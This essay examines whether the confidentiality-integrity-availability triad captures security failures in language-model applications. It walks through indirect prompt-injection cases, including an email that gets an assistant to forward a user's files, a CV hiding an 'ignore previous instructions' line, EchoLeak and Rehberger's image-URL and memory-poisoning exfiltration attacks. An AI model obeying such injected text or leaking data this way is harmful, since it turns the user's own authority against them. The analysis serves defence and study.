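# Beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability: security frameworks for systems built on language models

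## The triad and how a language-model application works

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from people who have no right to read it, change it or cut others off from it. Its usual definition lists three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Practitioners call them the CIA triad, or simply the triad. The ideas behind the triad go back to the early 1970s, when the pressing problem was how to let many people share one computer without giving them access to one another's files.

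A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and companies now build such models into products that answer email, write software and search through documents. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text. Someone who can put words where the model will read them may therefore be able to steer the product without stealing a password or finding a bug. Security researchers disagree about how well the triad describes this kind of failure, and about what, if anything, should supplement or replace it.

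### The three properties

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and programs authorised to see it. A hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's test results out of curiosity breaches confidentiality. Integrity means that information stays accurate and complete. A student who changes a C to an A in the university's records breaches integrity, even without looking at anyone else's marks. Availability means that authorised people can reach and use information when they need it. If a flood of junk traffic takes a railway's ticketing site offline, the site loses availability even though its records are still correct and private.

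These wordings stay close to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definitions, which Lundgren and Möller (2017) quote before criticising them in *Defining Information Security*. Lundgren and Möller call the triad the dominant definition in the literature. Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Data Integrity*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call the properties the "three pillars of information security". Congress has also put the three properties into law. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* defines information security as protecting data and systems against unauthorised use, disclosure, alteration and the like in order to provide them.

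The official definitions differ slightly, most of all on integrity. ISO defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness", without mentioning how an error came about. The American statute defines it as protection against *improper* modification or destruction, and includes authenticity and nonrepudiation (the assurance that someone who sent a message cannot later deny it). If a clerk mistypes a date of birth, the record lacks integrity under ISO's definition, but under the statute that depends on whether a typing mistake counts as improper.

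The division into three is older than its name. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same machines. An appendix on methods of attack lists three "classical objectives" of an intruder: to recover information, to manipulate it, and to deny or degrade service. Anderson already called this the traditional way of stating the threat. An intruder might well have one of these goals in the end, but Anderson thought the goals did not explain why anyone should worry about computers in particular. Anderson's concern was that a hostile person could write and run programs on the machine.

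Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the list the form that later writers took over. They credited Anderson among other specialists and sorted security violations into three categories:

- **Unauthorised release.** Someone without authorisation reads stored information and takes advantage of it. Saltzer and Schroeder also put here the unauthorised use of a proprietary program, and traffic analysis, in which an intruder sees only the pattern of use and infers the content from that.
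- **Unauthorised modification.** Someone without authorisation changes stored information. The intruder need not be able to see what has changed.
- **Unauthorised denial of use.** An intruder stops an authorised user from reading or changing information. Their examples run from crashing the system to "firing a bullet into a computer".

The triad replaces each violation in this list with the property it destroys. Cherdantseva and Hilton (2012), in *The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to Today*, match the two lists item by item. They trace the triad to work by Leo, Owens and Tipton at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 1986 and 1987, though other accounts credit the abbreviation to Steve Lipner, who contributed an appendix to Anderson's report. According to Cherdantseva and Hilton, the triad was meant to explain the broad goals of security to managers in words they would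 understand, not to define security precisely and completely. Lundgren and Möller reject this defence because many standards and the profession's textbooks do use the triad as a definition. Rival lists have circulated for decades, including Donn Parker's six elements of 1998.

The three properties did not always carry equal weight. Military agencies funded most of the research before the early 1980s, and their main concern was secrecy. Cherdantseva and Hilton date the rise of integrity to 1987, when Clark and Wilson argued that unauthorised modification was the greater danger for a business. Cherdantseva and Hilton also give the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988 and disabled machines, much of the credit for establishing availability as part of the triad.

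Researchers also turned two of the properties into formal policies, which are rules exact enough for a machine to enforce. The Bell–LaPadula model of 1973 protects confidentiality. It assigns security levels to people and documents and forbids anyone to read above their own level or write below it, so secrets cannot flow downwards. Kenneth Biba's model of 1977 protects integrity by reversing those rules, so a trusted process may not read less trusted data and a less trusted process may not write to more trusted data.

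### What the definitions take for granted

Saltzer and Schroeder open with the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for the flights they are responsible for. The airline keeps the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The passenger list is a definite object, printing it is a definite operation, and the airline can specify in advance which employees may do it. The triad needs assets that are this clearly defined, because confidentiality, integrity and availability are always properties of something.

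The triad also requires a distinction between authorised and unauthorised access. Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorised" to mean contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. A computer's access rules are an attempt to express that desire, but they may not match it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

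Lundgren and Möller argue that security can fail before any of the triad's three properties is breached. They imagine a variant of Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, who was authorised to open every document he collected. Under the triad, the breach comes only when he hands the documents to an outsider, but Lundgren and Möller think it comes earlier. In another of their cases, someone takes the children of a system's chief administrator hostage. The hostage-taker can now have anything done to the system, yet all three properties remain intact until the administrator acts.

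The hostage case shows that the triad, read strictly, does not cover who is in control. The case is a weaker objection if security means the *likelihood* that the three properties will survive, because that likelihood falls as soon as the children disappear. Lundgren and Möller reject this graded reading as well. In their counter-example, the outsider receives the secret documents but dies in a police raid before using them. Confidentiality has certainly failed, but in their view the information is no less secure than if the handover had never happened. Many security officers would say that it was less secure, at least until the raid.

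The remaining assumption is that a careful reading of a program's code tells you what the program will do. Saltzer and Schroeder list certifying that hardware and software "are actually implemented as intended" among the ordinary techniques of security, and they advise keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that people can inspect them line by line. They did not think this was easy, because preventing *all* unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and to prove that a system meets it you would have to anticipate every possible threat.

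One of Anderson's attacks shows what failure looked like under this view. The operators of a Honeywell time-sharing system had restricted ordinary users to cut-down versions of the programming languages FORTRAN and BASIC. The attacker filled a FORTRAN array, a table meant for numbers, with machine instructions, then jumped into it using a kind of GO TO statement that the compiler failed to check, so the computer executed the data as a program. The attacker used this access to make the file system look up a series of nonsense user names. For each one, the system copied part of its master list of users and passwords into memory that the attacker could read, reported that the name was invalid, and did not erase the copy. Every step depended on a fault at a specific place in the code, and a programmer who found the fault could fix it.

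In Anderson's Trojan horse attack, by contrast, the code has no fault. The attacker offers a useful program, such as a text editor, that also copies the files it opens to somewhere the attacker can reach them. The attack works because nobody on the victim's side has read the code.

### How an application builds its context

A language model's behaviour does not come from rules that a programmer wrote. It comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training on a very large body of text has adjusted. Before the model can use a piece of text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a number. From a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

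$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. In the standard design the sequence is the model's only input, so there is no separate channel for commands.

The model also keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the application around it has to supply whatever the model needs each time. The *context* is all the text the model receives for one response. It can include the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, tool results, and notes the application saved from earlier sessions (called "memory").

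When a user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox, roughly the following happens, though the details vary between products.

1. The application starts the context with instructions that the developer wrote long before, usually called the system prompt. They describe the assistant's job and list the tools it may use. In this case there are tools for reading mail, searching the user's files and sending mail, each with a short description in plain language.
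2. The application adds the user's request, converts the whole text into tokens and runs the model.
3. The model cannot summarise messages it has not seen, so it produces a tool call: a short, structured piece of text that names the mail-reading tool and asks for, say, the twenty latest messages.
4. Ordinary code outside the model recognises the tool call, logs in to the mail server with the user's credentials and fetches the messages.
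5. The application adds the text of all twenty messages to the context and runs the model again, now over the longer sequence.
6. The model produces either another tool call, in which case the application goes back to step 4, or the summary, which the application shows to the user.

Retrieved documents enter the context the same way as the emails. If the user asks about the company's travel policy, the application searches a collection of documents and pastes the best-matching passages into the context before the model answers.

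Developers label the parts of the sequence with special marker tokens, which show where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and which text came back from a tool. Model makers train their models to treat these parts differently, and a careful application also stops outsiders from forging the markers. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Training makes it likely, not certain, that a model will follow them, and the model still computes every later token partly from the words of the twentieth email.

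An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, files or code. The word can mislead, because the model itself only produces text. Ordinary code running in a loop around the model turns some of that text into actions, using whatever permissions the user or the developer has granted. An email that the model decided to send reaches the mail server like any other message from the user's account.

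### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the twenty emails comes from a stranger. The email contains an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, for the assistant to forward all the user's files to an outside address.

The user clearly wants the assistant to treat the sentence as part of the material to summarize, and a good summary might mention that one message contains a suspicious request. The model may do that. It may also produce a tool call that searches the user's files, another that mails them to the stranger, and then a good summary of the other nineteen messages. If it does, it has treated text it was given to read as an instruction to follow, an error we can call *instruction-data confusion*.

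*Prompt injection* is an attack that exploits instruction-data confusion. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the application, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the developer's instructions and approve a refund. The inbox attack is *indirect* because the hostile text arrives in content that the system retrieves. The user is the victim and may never see that text. The attacker needs only the user's email address and a guess that an assistant will read the mail, not an account on the system or knowledge of its code.

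*Untrusted content* is any part of the context that someone other than the developer or the user could have written. It includes emails from strangers, messages from colleagues, web pages, shared documents, calendar invitations and comments in downloaded software. Most of it is harmless, and much of it is what the user wants the assistant to read.

### The confused deputy

The inbox attack resembles a problem that security specialists named long before language models existed, the confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a FORTRAN compiler, the program that translates FORTRAN code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics about its use. A customer who ran the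 compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.

The company also kept its billing records in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output, using authority it held for another purpose to change a file that the customer had no right to touch.

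Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from the operators, but it had no way to specify which authority to use when it opened a file. A *confused deputy* now usually means a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

Much of Hardy's short paper describes fixes that do not work. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files and might hold more later. It could refuse every file name in SYSX, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to send output there. No line of code was faulty when written, and the code that wrote the debugging output became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was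 using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the scheme grew complicated.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder had described as an unforgeable ticket whose holder may use a particular object. Under that scheme, a customer gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name. The capability identifies the file and carries permission to write to it, and a customer with no right to the billing file has no such capability to give.

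The email assistant fits the definition of a confused deputy well. It has the user's authority to read files and send mail, which the stranger lacks, and the stranger's email gets it to use that authority on the stranger's behalf. The mail server checks the assistant's permission and finds it valid, as Tymshare's operating system did with the compiler's. The resemblance is weaker in how the deputy gets confused. Hardy's customer entered a file name where the compiler expected one, and the compiler's code determined what it did with that name. The stranger's sentence is one line among thousands in a text to be summarized, and whether it leads to any action depends on how the model interprets it.

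## What the triad is said to miss

In the inbox attack, the mail server's check of the assistant's permission would have had the same result if the user had really made the request. Critics of the triad start from cases like this, in which every access check is correct and the user still loses the files.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, state the complaint most clearly. Their subject is penetration testing, in which an organisation hires specialists to attack its own systems and report how far they got. They argue that an attacker may now change what a system does without crossing an authorisation boundary, gaining extra privileges or keeping a foothold inside. A prompt, a document, a web page or any other input that the system accepts by design may be enough. As an argument about the triad, the complaint runs like this:

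1. Under the triad, security fails when someone reads, changes or blocks an asset without authority.
2. Injected text arrives by a route that the system's owner opened on purpose, and it changes no stored asset.
3. The model then does the harm with valid authority.
4. Therefore the harm counts as a security failure late, once it has reached some asset, or it never counts.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues object more narrowly to the idea that a successful attack has to compromise a resource such as a server, a database or a set of credentials. They grant that testers already judge their findings by the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a file leaked through a permitted tool is still a breach of confidentiality. Their argument may therefore hold against a narrow idea of breaking in but not against the triad itself.

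### The inbox and the CV

The inbox attack is one test of the premises. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described another in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then pastes in the CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the document telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and gets the interview if the model complies.

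The premise about the route holds in both cases, since anyone may write to an email address and the recruiter asked for CVs. Neither attacker changes a stored asset in the ordinary sense, because a mailbox exists to receive new messages and the CV on file is the one the candidate wrote.

A defender of the triad could reply that the asset is the context, and that the attacker has corrupted it. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, do treat an agent's accumulated context as something to protect. (Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform they build on.) They use a hash chain, a running fingerprint that changes with every addition:

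$$H_{n+1} = \text{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, r)$$

Here $H_n$ is the fingerprint so far, $\sigma$ is the signature on the request that authorised the addition, $r$ is the result returned, and the bars mean joining the pieces end to end. If anyone later inserts or deletes text, the fingerprint will not match. The stranger's email would still pass, because the application requested the twenty latest messages with the user's authority, the mail server returned them unaltered, and the hostile sentence entered the chain as part of $r$. To stop the model from acting on that sentence, Rajagopalan and Rao need other parts of their design, chiefly signed instructions and rules about which resources a task may access.

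The premise about valid authority is weaker. The assistant had *permission* to send mail, but the user did not want to send files to a stranger, so the sending was unauthorised in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar distinction, testing whether a particular action and each of its sensitive details are authorised, not just whether the program may use the tool. By that test the forwarding was unauthorised from the start. The premise is therefore true only if authority means what access controls check, rather than what the triad's founders meant. It fits the CV case better, because the recruiter did authorise the model to score CVs and only the reason for the score was wrong.

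The two cases also lead to different conclusions. Under the triad, the inbox attack counts as a breach only once the files reach the stranger, when confidentiality has indisputably failed. But the attack had already worked when the model took the stranger's sentence for an instruction. If the network had gone down at that moment, no file would have leaked, but the stranger would have controlled the assistant just as much. Lundgren and Möller's hostage-taker is in the same position before the administrator acts.

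Whether the CV attack counts as a breach of integrity depends on the definition. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*, most of which concern the unauthorised alteration of data. Under those, the attack doesn't count, because nobody altered the CV and the score is a new record made by the program meant to make it. Under ISO's definition, "accuracy and completeness", the attack does count, because the score is wrong. But the score would also be wrong if the candidate had lied about a degree, which most people would call fraud and not a breach of security. NIST's separate entry for *system integrity* fits better. It describes a system that performs its intended function unimpaired, "free from unauthorized manipulation". The hidden sentence stops the system from assessing the CV, whereas a lie about a degree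 only gives it false information to assess.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a real attack very like the inbox attack. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email from outside could lead Copilot to gather internal data and leak it in a web request. The attacker needed no account, and the employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published it in June 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

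EchoLeak also has official severity scores, which range from 0 to 10 and are based partly on a separate grade for each property of the triad. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 and NIST scored it 7.5. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2025* (2025) lists the grades behind these scores. Both organisations graded the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also graded the loss of integrity as low and recorded that the attack crossed a security boundary, while NIST found neither a loss of integrity nor a crossed boundary.

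This is only weak evidence that the triad fails on such attacks. NIST's analysts gave the same stock explanation about boundaries for eleven other Microsoft flaws in the same report, so they may have had little detail to go on. Both organisations recorded the leak, but they disagreed about integrity, the only part of the triad where the stranger's control over the assistant could appear.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request was sent from the service's side, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no trace of it. This is still a breach of confidentiality, but the victim's organisation might never find out about it.

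### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

David C is technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which keeps most staff surnames secret. The blog post is for security professionals who know SQL injection well and assume that prompt injection is the same problem in a new setting, a comparison David C calls dangerous.

SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and its programmer builds each query by pasting the visitor's input between two quotation marks. If a visitor types a quotation mark, which ends the surname early, and then some SQL, the database runs that SQL along with the programmer's. Anderson's attack on the Honeywell system, in which the computer executed numbers from a table as a program, was of the same kind.

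The fix is a *parameterised query*. The programmer sends the database a query with a gap where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database determines the query's structure without using the surname, so no surname can become a command. Nobody has to recognise an attack for this to work. David C gives a hardware parallel, a feature of ARM processors that tags regions of memory by purpose and enforces the separation.

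A language model has no such gap. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV become parts of one sequence. Developers can try to detect injected text, train the model to prioritise real instructions, or mark which parts are data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They can make an attack less likely to succeed, but none gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

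David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy that its programmers could repair by making each file name carry its own permission. David C argues that nobody can make the equivalent repair to a model, so organisations should treat prompt injection as a risk that precautions cannot eliminate. Most of the post's design advice is meant to help them reduce the chance of an attack and limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

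The post ends by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which has been around for nearly thirty years. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. Better defaults eventually made the attack rare. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, and there may be no equivalent of parameterised queries to stop it.

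The contrast between a guarantee and a tendency seems right, and it is the most useful part of the argument. The step from "the model only predicts the next token" to "no complete fix will come" is less secure. A system that predicts tokens can learn many regularities, and one of them might be that text after a certain marker never contains instructions to follow. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably a model can learn this. David C mostly allows for this uncertainty, writing of "a good chance" that no proper fix will arrive. The post does say once that the risk can't be mitigated, but it then lists ways to mitigate it, so this presumably means that nobody can remove the risk entirely.

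Not every authority accepts the contrast. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes prompt injection as a form of command injection. Its *CWE-1427* rates cleaning user input as a highly effective defence. In the example given, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two entries in the catalogue. An attacker follows one of the entry numbers with a request for a pirate poem about parrots, and gets the poem. The suggested fix is to accept only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits.

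That repair works because a valid entry number has a fixed form, whereas honest CVs and emails do not. Rajagopalan and Rao give the example of an attacker who replaces "steal credentials" with "locate authentication files for security audit", a phrase that could come from a real audit. According to Reddy and Gujral, the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's injection filter because it read like an ordinary request to the employee. MITRE itself notes that indirect prompt injection may belong under a different weakness. The two organisations disagree less than their labels suggest. Cleaning the input works well when valid input is short and regular, but an assistant that reads people's mail has to accept text of varying length and form.

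### Three meanings of "misses"

SQL injection somewhat weakens the case against the triad. The visitor's text arrives through a form that the shop provides for visitors, and the query runs with the website's own valid database login. Critics cite these same two features as evidence that the triad does not cover prompt injection, yet security specialists dealt with SQL injection for decades and kept using the triad. The objection therefore needs to be more specific. The critics could mean that the triad cannot be used to classify the failure, that it cannot be used to locate the cause, or that it does not help a defender decide what to do.

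The claim about classification is the weakest. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) sorted real prompt-injection exploits under the triad's three properties, including exploits against products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) still sorts agent failures this way. It puts exposed system prompts under confidentiality, corrupted memory and tool calls under integrity, and endless planning loops under availability. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls the triad "still the most meaningful notion" for safety and security, and extends integrity to cover a model's inputs, the model itself and its outputs. Two other surveys, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), add properties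 but keep the original three.

The triad can accommodate even quite subtle cases, but the resulting classification can be too loose to be much use. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a booking service that gives an agent false information about layovers so that it favours a worse flight. The paper classifies this as an integrity failure, although the service gives the agent no order. If integrity means that the system does what it should, nearly every failure is a failure of integrity, and the label conveys little information. MITRE lists prompt injection under all three properties and calls its consequences "entirely contextual".

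The claim about causes is stronger. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an agent can leak data. It may obey an instruction in an email to forward the user's files. It may run a stranger's image-generation tool whose hidden code copies the user's login key to a remote server. Or it may retrieve a private budget for one user, keep the figures in memory, and include them in a later answer to someone else. All of these are breaches of confidentiality, but they need different fixes. In the email case, the model misread its input. In the image tool case, the model may have made no mistake, and the budget can leak without any hostile text.

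Still, the triad never located causes, and it was not built to. A laptop left on a train and a successful SQL injection are both breaches of confidentiality. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations by their result, and engineers have long kept separate catalogues of causes, including MITRE's. But the older tools for finding causes work less well with a language model, because some failures can't be traced to a particular line of code. Anderson could trace an attack to an unchecked GO TO statement. In EchoLeak, no line of code made Copilot treat an email as an order, although investigators did find some faults that a programmer can correct, including a filter that let certain links through and a trusted service that relayed a request to an outside address.

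The claim about what to do is the strongest, because people use the triad as a practical guide. They list their assets, consider how each could lose each property, and choose controls to match: access rules and encryption for confidentiality, checksums and digital signatures for integrity, and spare capacity for availability. In the CV case, neither a signature nor encryption would stop the attack. A signature would prove that the candidate wrote the hidden sentence, and encryption would keep the CV from outsiders, but the attacker is the candidate. In the inbox case, the access rules already admit the assistant. If the developer tightens them until the assistant cannot read the user's files, it also cannot answer questions about them.

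The advice in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* has the same difficulty. It recommends two integrity measures, cryptographic checks on external data sources and separate authorisation for every tool call. The checks might confirm that the email came from the stranger's real address, but the model would still read it. The authorisation could stop the files from leaving if somebody has written a rule that a stranger's words may not start a transfer. Such a rule specifies whose text may cause which action, and nobody could derive it from the definition of integrity.

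Penetration testers face a similar problem, because they have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' main example, planted text leads a security team's assistant to downgrade a serious alert. A tester who looked only for stolen credentials or an altered database would report that the attack had failed.

A fair objection is that no definition tells anyone what to do. The triad has always needed design principles alongside it, such as Saltzer and Schroeder's own rule that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. A designer who followed that rule might well decide that a program for summarising mail should not be able to send any. The objection limits the criticism to the triad used alone. But for SQL injection, security practice eventually produced a cure, and after that it hardly mattered that the triad had not pointed to it. If David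 C is right, language models have no such cure, so a defender has to decide what a model may do after it has read something hostile, and the triad gives almost no help with that decision.

### What a framing built around models would have to capture

Agents run other people's software as well as reading text. Qu and colleagues describe agent systems whose users install "skills", small add-ons written by strangers, often without any central review. In one campaign, ClawHavoc, attackers placed more than 1,000 malicious skills on a public marketplace to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. An audit of 42,447 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, though a vulnerability may be an honest mistake. A malicious skill is a modern version of Anderson's Trojan horse, except that the model also reads the skill's description, and He and colleagues warn that the description can itself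 contain an injected instruction.

Testing is harder too, because a model may respond differently to the same input on different runs. Suppose an injected email succeeds on 3% of attempts (this share is its *attack success rate*). A single test will miss it 97 times out of 100, and ten tests will all miss it about 74% of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker who makes $n$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability

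$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For $p = 0.03$ and $n = 100$, that is about 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the figure is only a guide. Still, the attacker can tolerate many more failures than the defender can. MITRE advises developers to run each test several times and to retest whenever the model changes. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to report how often an attack worked and under what conditions.

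A framing made for these systems would therefore have to capture six things:

- The source of an instruction. "Send me the latest sales figures" is a job to do when the user types it, and only something to mention when it turns up in a stranger's email.
- The authority used in acting on it. A user who asks an assistant to email a report to a colleague has not authorised a second copy to an address that appears inside the report.
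- Influence by content that gives no instruction. A paper that describes itself as the best work in its field can push a reviewing agent towards a favourable verdict, as Qu and colleagues note.
- Corruption that persists in memory or weights. A false note that an email planted in an assistant's memory can outlast the email, and chats that look harmless one by one can, as He and colleagues warn, spoil a model whose developer later trains on them.
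- Untrusted tools. A calendar add-on can arrange meetings exactly as advertised while its hidden code copies the user's contacts to somebody else's server.
- Behaviour that varies between runs. The same hostile email may produce a harmless summary on Monday and a leak on Tuesday, although nobody has touched the software in between.

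## The case for keeping the triad

None of these six requirements rules out the triad. Some researchers think it already covers attacks on AI systems, because every such attack ends in a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard, would also keep the three properties but not weigh them equally. In his lecture *Integrity in a World of AI*, Schneier (2026) calls integrity the most elusive of the three and, now that AI systems act for people, the most important.

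### Sorting real exploits

Rehberger made the practical case in 2024 with a catalogue of attacks on products already in use. Eight of its sixteen scenarios concern confidentiality. One of the most common flaws involved the way chat applications display pictures, which they have to fetch from a web address. An injected instruction could make the model write an address on the attacker's server, with the user's private data added to the end. When the application fetched the picture, the attacker could read the data in the request. Rehberger found this flaw in eleven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. In another scenario, injected text made ChatGPT store a hostile instruction in its long-term memory, and the application then sent the attacker every later conversation.

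Rehberger's integrity examples include a Google document whose hidden text made the built-in assistant display a scam message with a phone number. In another, a hostile email could take effect only when a chosen person, such as the chief executive, opened it, because Microsoft's Copilot had access to its user's name and job title. The availability examples include an email that made Copilot refuse to summarise it, and a false memory that made ChatGPT refuse all further requests. Rehberger also tried to trap ChatGPT in an endless loop of tool calls, but failed because OpenAI had limited such loops to ten calls.

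Vendors have since fixed many of these flaws, but the catalogue still supports the claim that prompt injection can breach each of the three properties. It is less useful for choosing a defence. Under all three properties, Rehberger advises developers in similar wording to involve a person before the system takes sensitive actions, and to encode the model's output so that other software cannot run it as code. Most vendors had addressed integrity with a notice telling users that AI makes mistakes.

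Some of the sorting is also debatable. In one demonstration, Claude was operating a computer and followed instructions on a web page to download and run a program, which gave the attacker control of the machine. Rehberger classifies this under confidentiality, but someone who can run programs on a computer can usually read its files, change them, or shut the machine down.

### One game for all three properties

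Cryptographers used to trust a cipher until somebody broke it. They now define security as a game between a system and an attacker with stated powers, and try to prove that no efficient attacker can win much more often than chance. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, by Federico Villa and colleagues, aims to apply this approach to AI while keeping the triad.

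They describe an AI system in two phases. In the learning phase, the developer gathers training data and an algorithm turns it into a model, usually over several rounds. In the inference phase, the finished model $M$ takes a user's request $q$, together with the rest of the context $c$, and produces a result $r$:

$$r = \text{INFER}(q, c, M)$$

Villa and colleagues then define a good result with a predicate $\phi(q, c, r)$, a function that returns true if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and false otherwise. If someone asks for their next meeting and the assistant replies that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless, so $\phi$ is false. They state that $\phi$ is "not implementable", meaning that nobody can write a program to compute it, and they use it to define success rather than to test for it.

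They call a system *$p$-complete* if, with no attacker interfering, its results satisfy $\phi$ with probability at least $p$. The security game then adds an attacker:

1. The rules fix what the attacker may do. The possible powers are to inspect the model, tamper with the training data, insert text at the inference phase and put queries to the finished model.
2. The developer trains the model, and the attacker interferes if the rules allow it.
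3. The attacker chooses a request and, if the rules allow it, the rest of the context.
4. The model produces a result. The attacker wins if $\phi$ is false.

The game excludes trivial wins. An attacker who controlled all the training data could teach the model that elephants fly and then ask whether they do, but this would reveal nothing about how secure the design is. Since even an undisturbed system sometimes fails, the attacker's score counts only the failures beyond that baseline:

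$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1 - p)$$

If an assistant mishandles 4% of ordinary requests and an attacker can raise that to 30%, the attacker's advantage is 26 percentage points.

The game covers all three properties of the triad through $\phi$. A result makes $\phi$ false if it leaks a secret, gives a corrupted answer or gives no usable answer. This handles well the two cases that caused trouble for the triad. When the email assistant produces a tool call to forward the user's files, $\phi$ is already false, even if the network fails and no file leaves. The CV attack also makes $\phi$ false, because an approval dictated by a hidden sentence is not a valid assessment of the candidate. Villa and colleagues use a very similar example, in which a user asks for a summary of unread email and the system must not treat the messages as orders.

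This is probably the strongest version of the claim that the triad is enough, but the argument doesn't need the three properties as separate categories. Deleting the words confidentiality, integrity and availability from the paper would not change the game's rules or who wins. The paper also uses the labels loosely. It lists prompt injection under confidentiality when comparing attacks, but elsewhere describes the category that contains it as a violation of integrity. The argument depends entirely on $\phi$, and whether anyone can specify $\phi$ well enough in advance is a separate question.

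The formalism does give designers something they could not get from a list of properties. Villa and colleagues consider a system with two parts, a "creative" model that proposes results and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects them. If the first is $p_1$-complete and the second $p_2$-complete, the pair satisfies

$$p \geq p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

so parts that succeed 98% and 97% of the time give a system that succeeds at least 95% of the time. Similarly, an attacker's chance of beating the pair is no greater than the sum of the chances of beating each part. The theorem assumes that the boring model is itself secure. That is a large assumption if it also has to read the stranger's email, and the paper criticises an existing design, Conseca, for using one language model to protect another from attacks that work on both.

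### A conflict between secrecy and learning

Villa and colleagues also prove that a strict form of confidentiality for training data is incompatible with a useful model. In this version of the game, the attacker supplies $n-1$ of the $n$ training items and two candidates for the last one, and a coin toss decides which candidate is included. The attacker then inspects the trained model and guesses which candidate was used. The training data is confidential to within $\varepsilon$ if no efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$.

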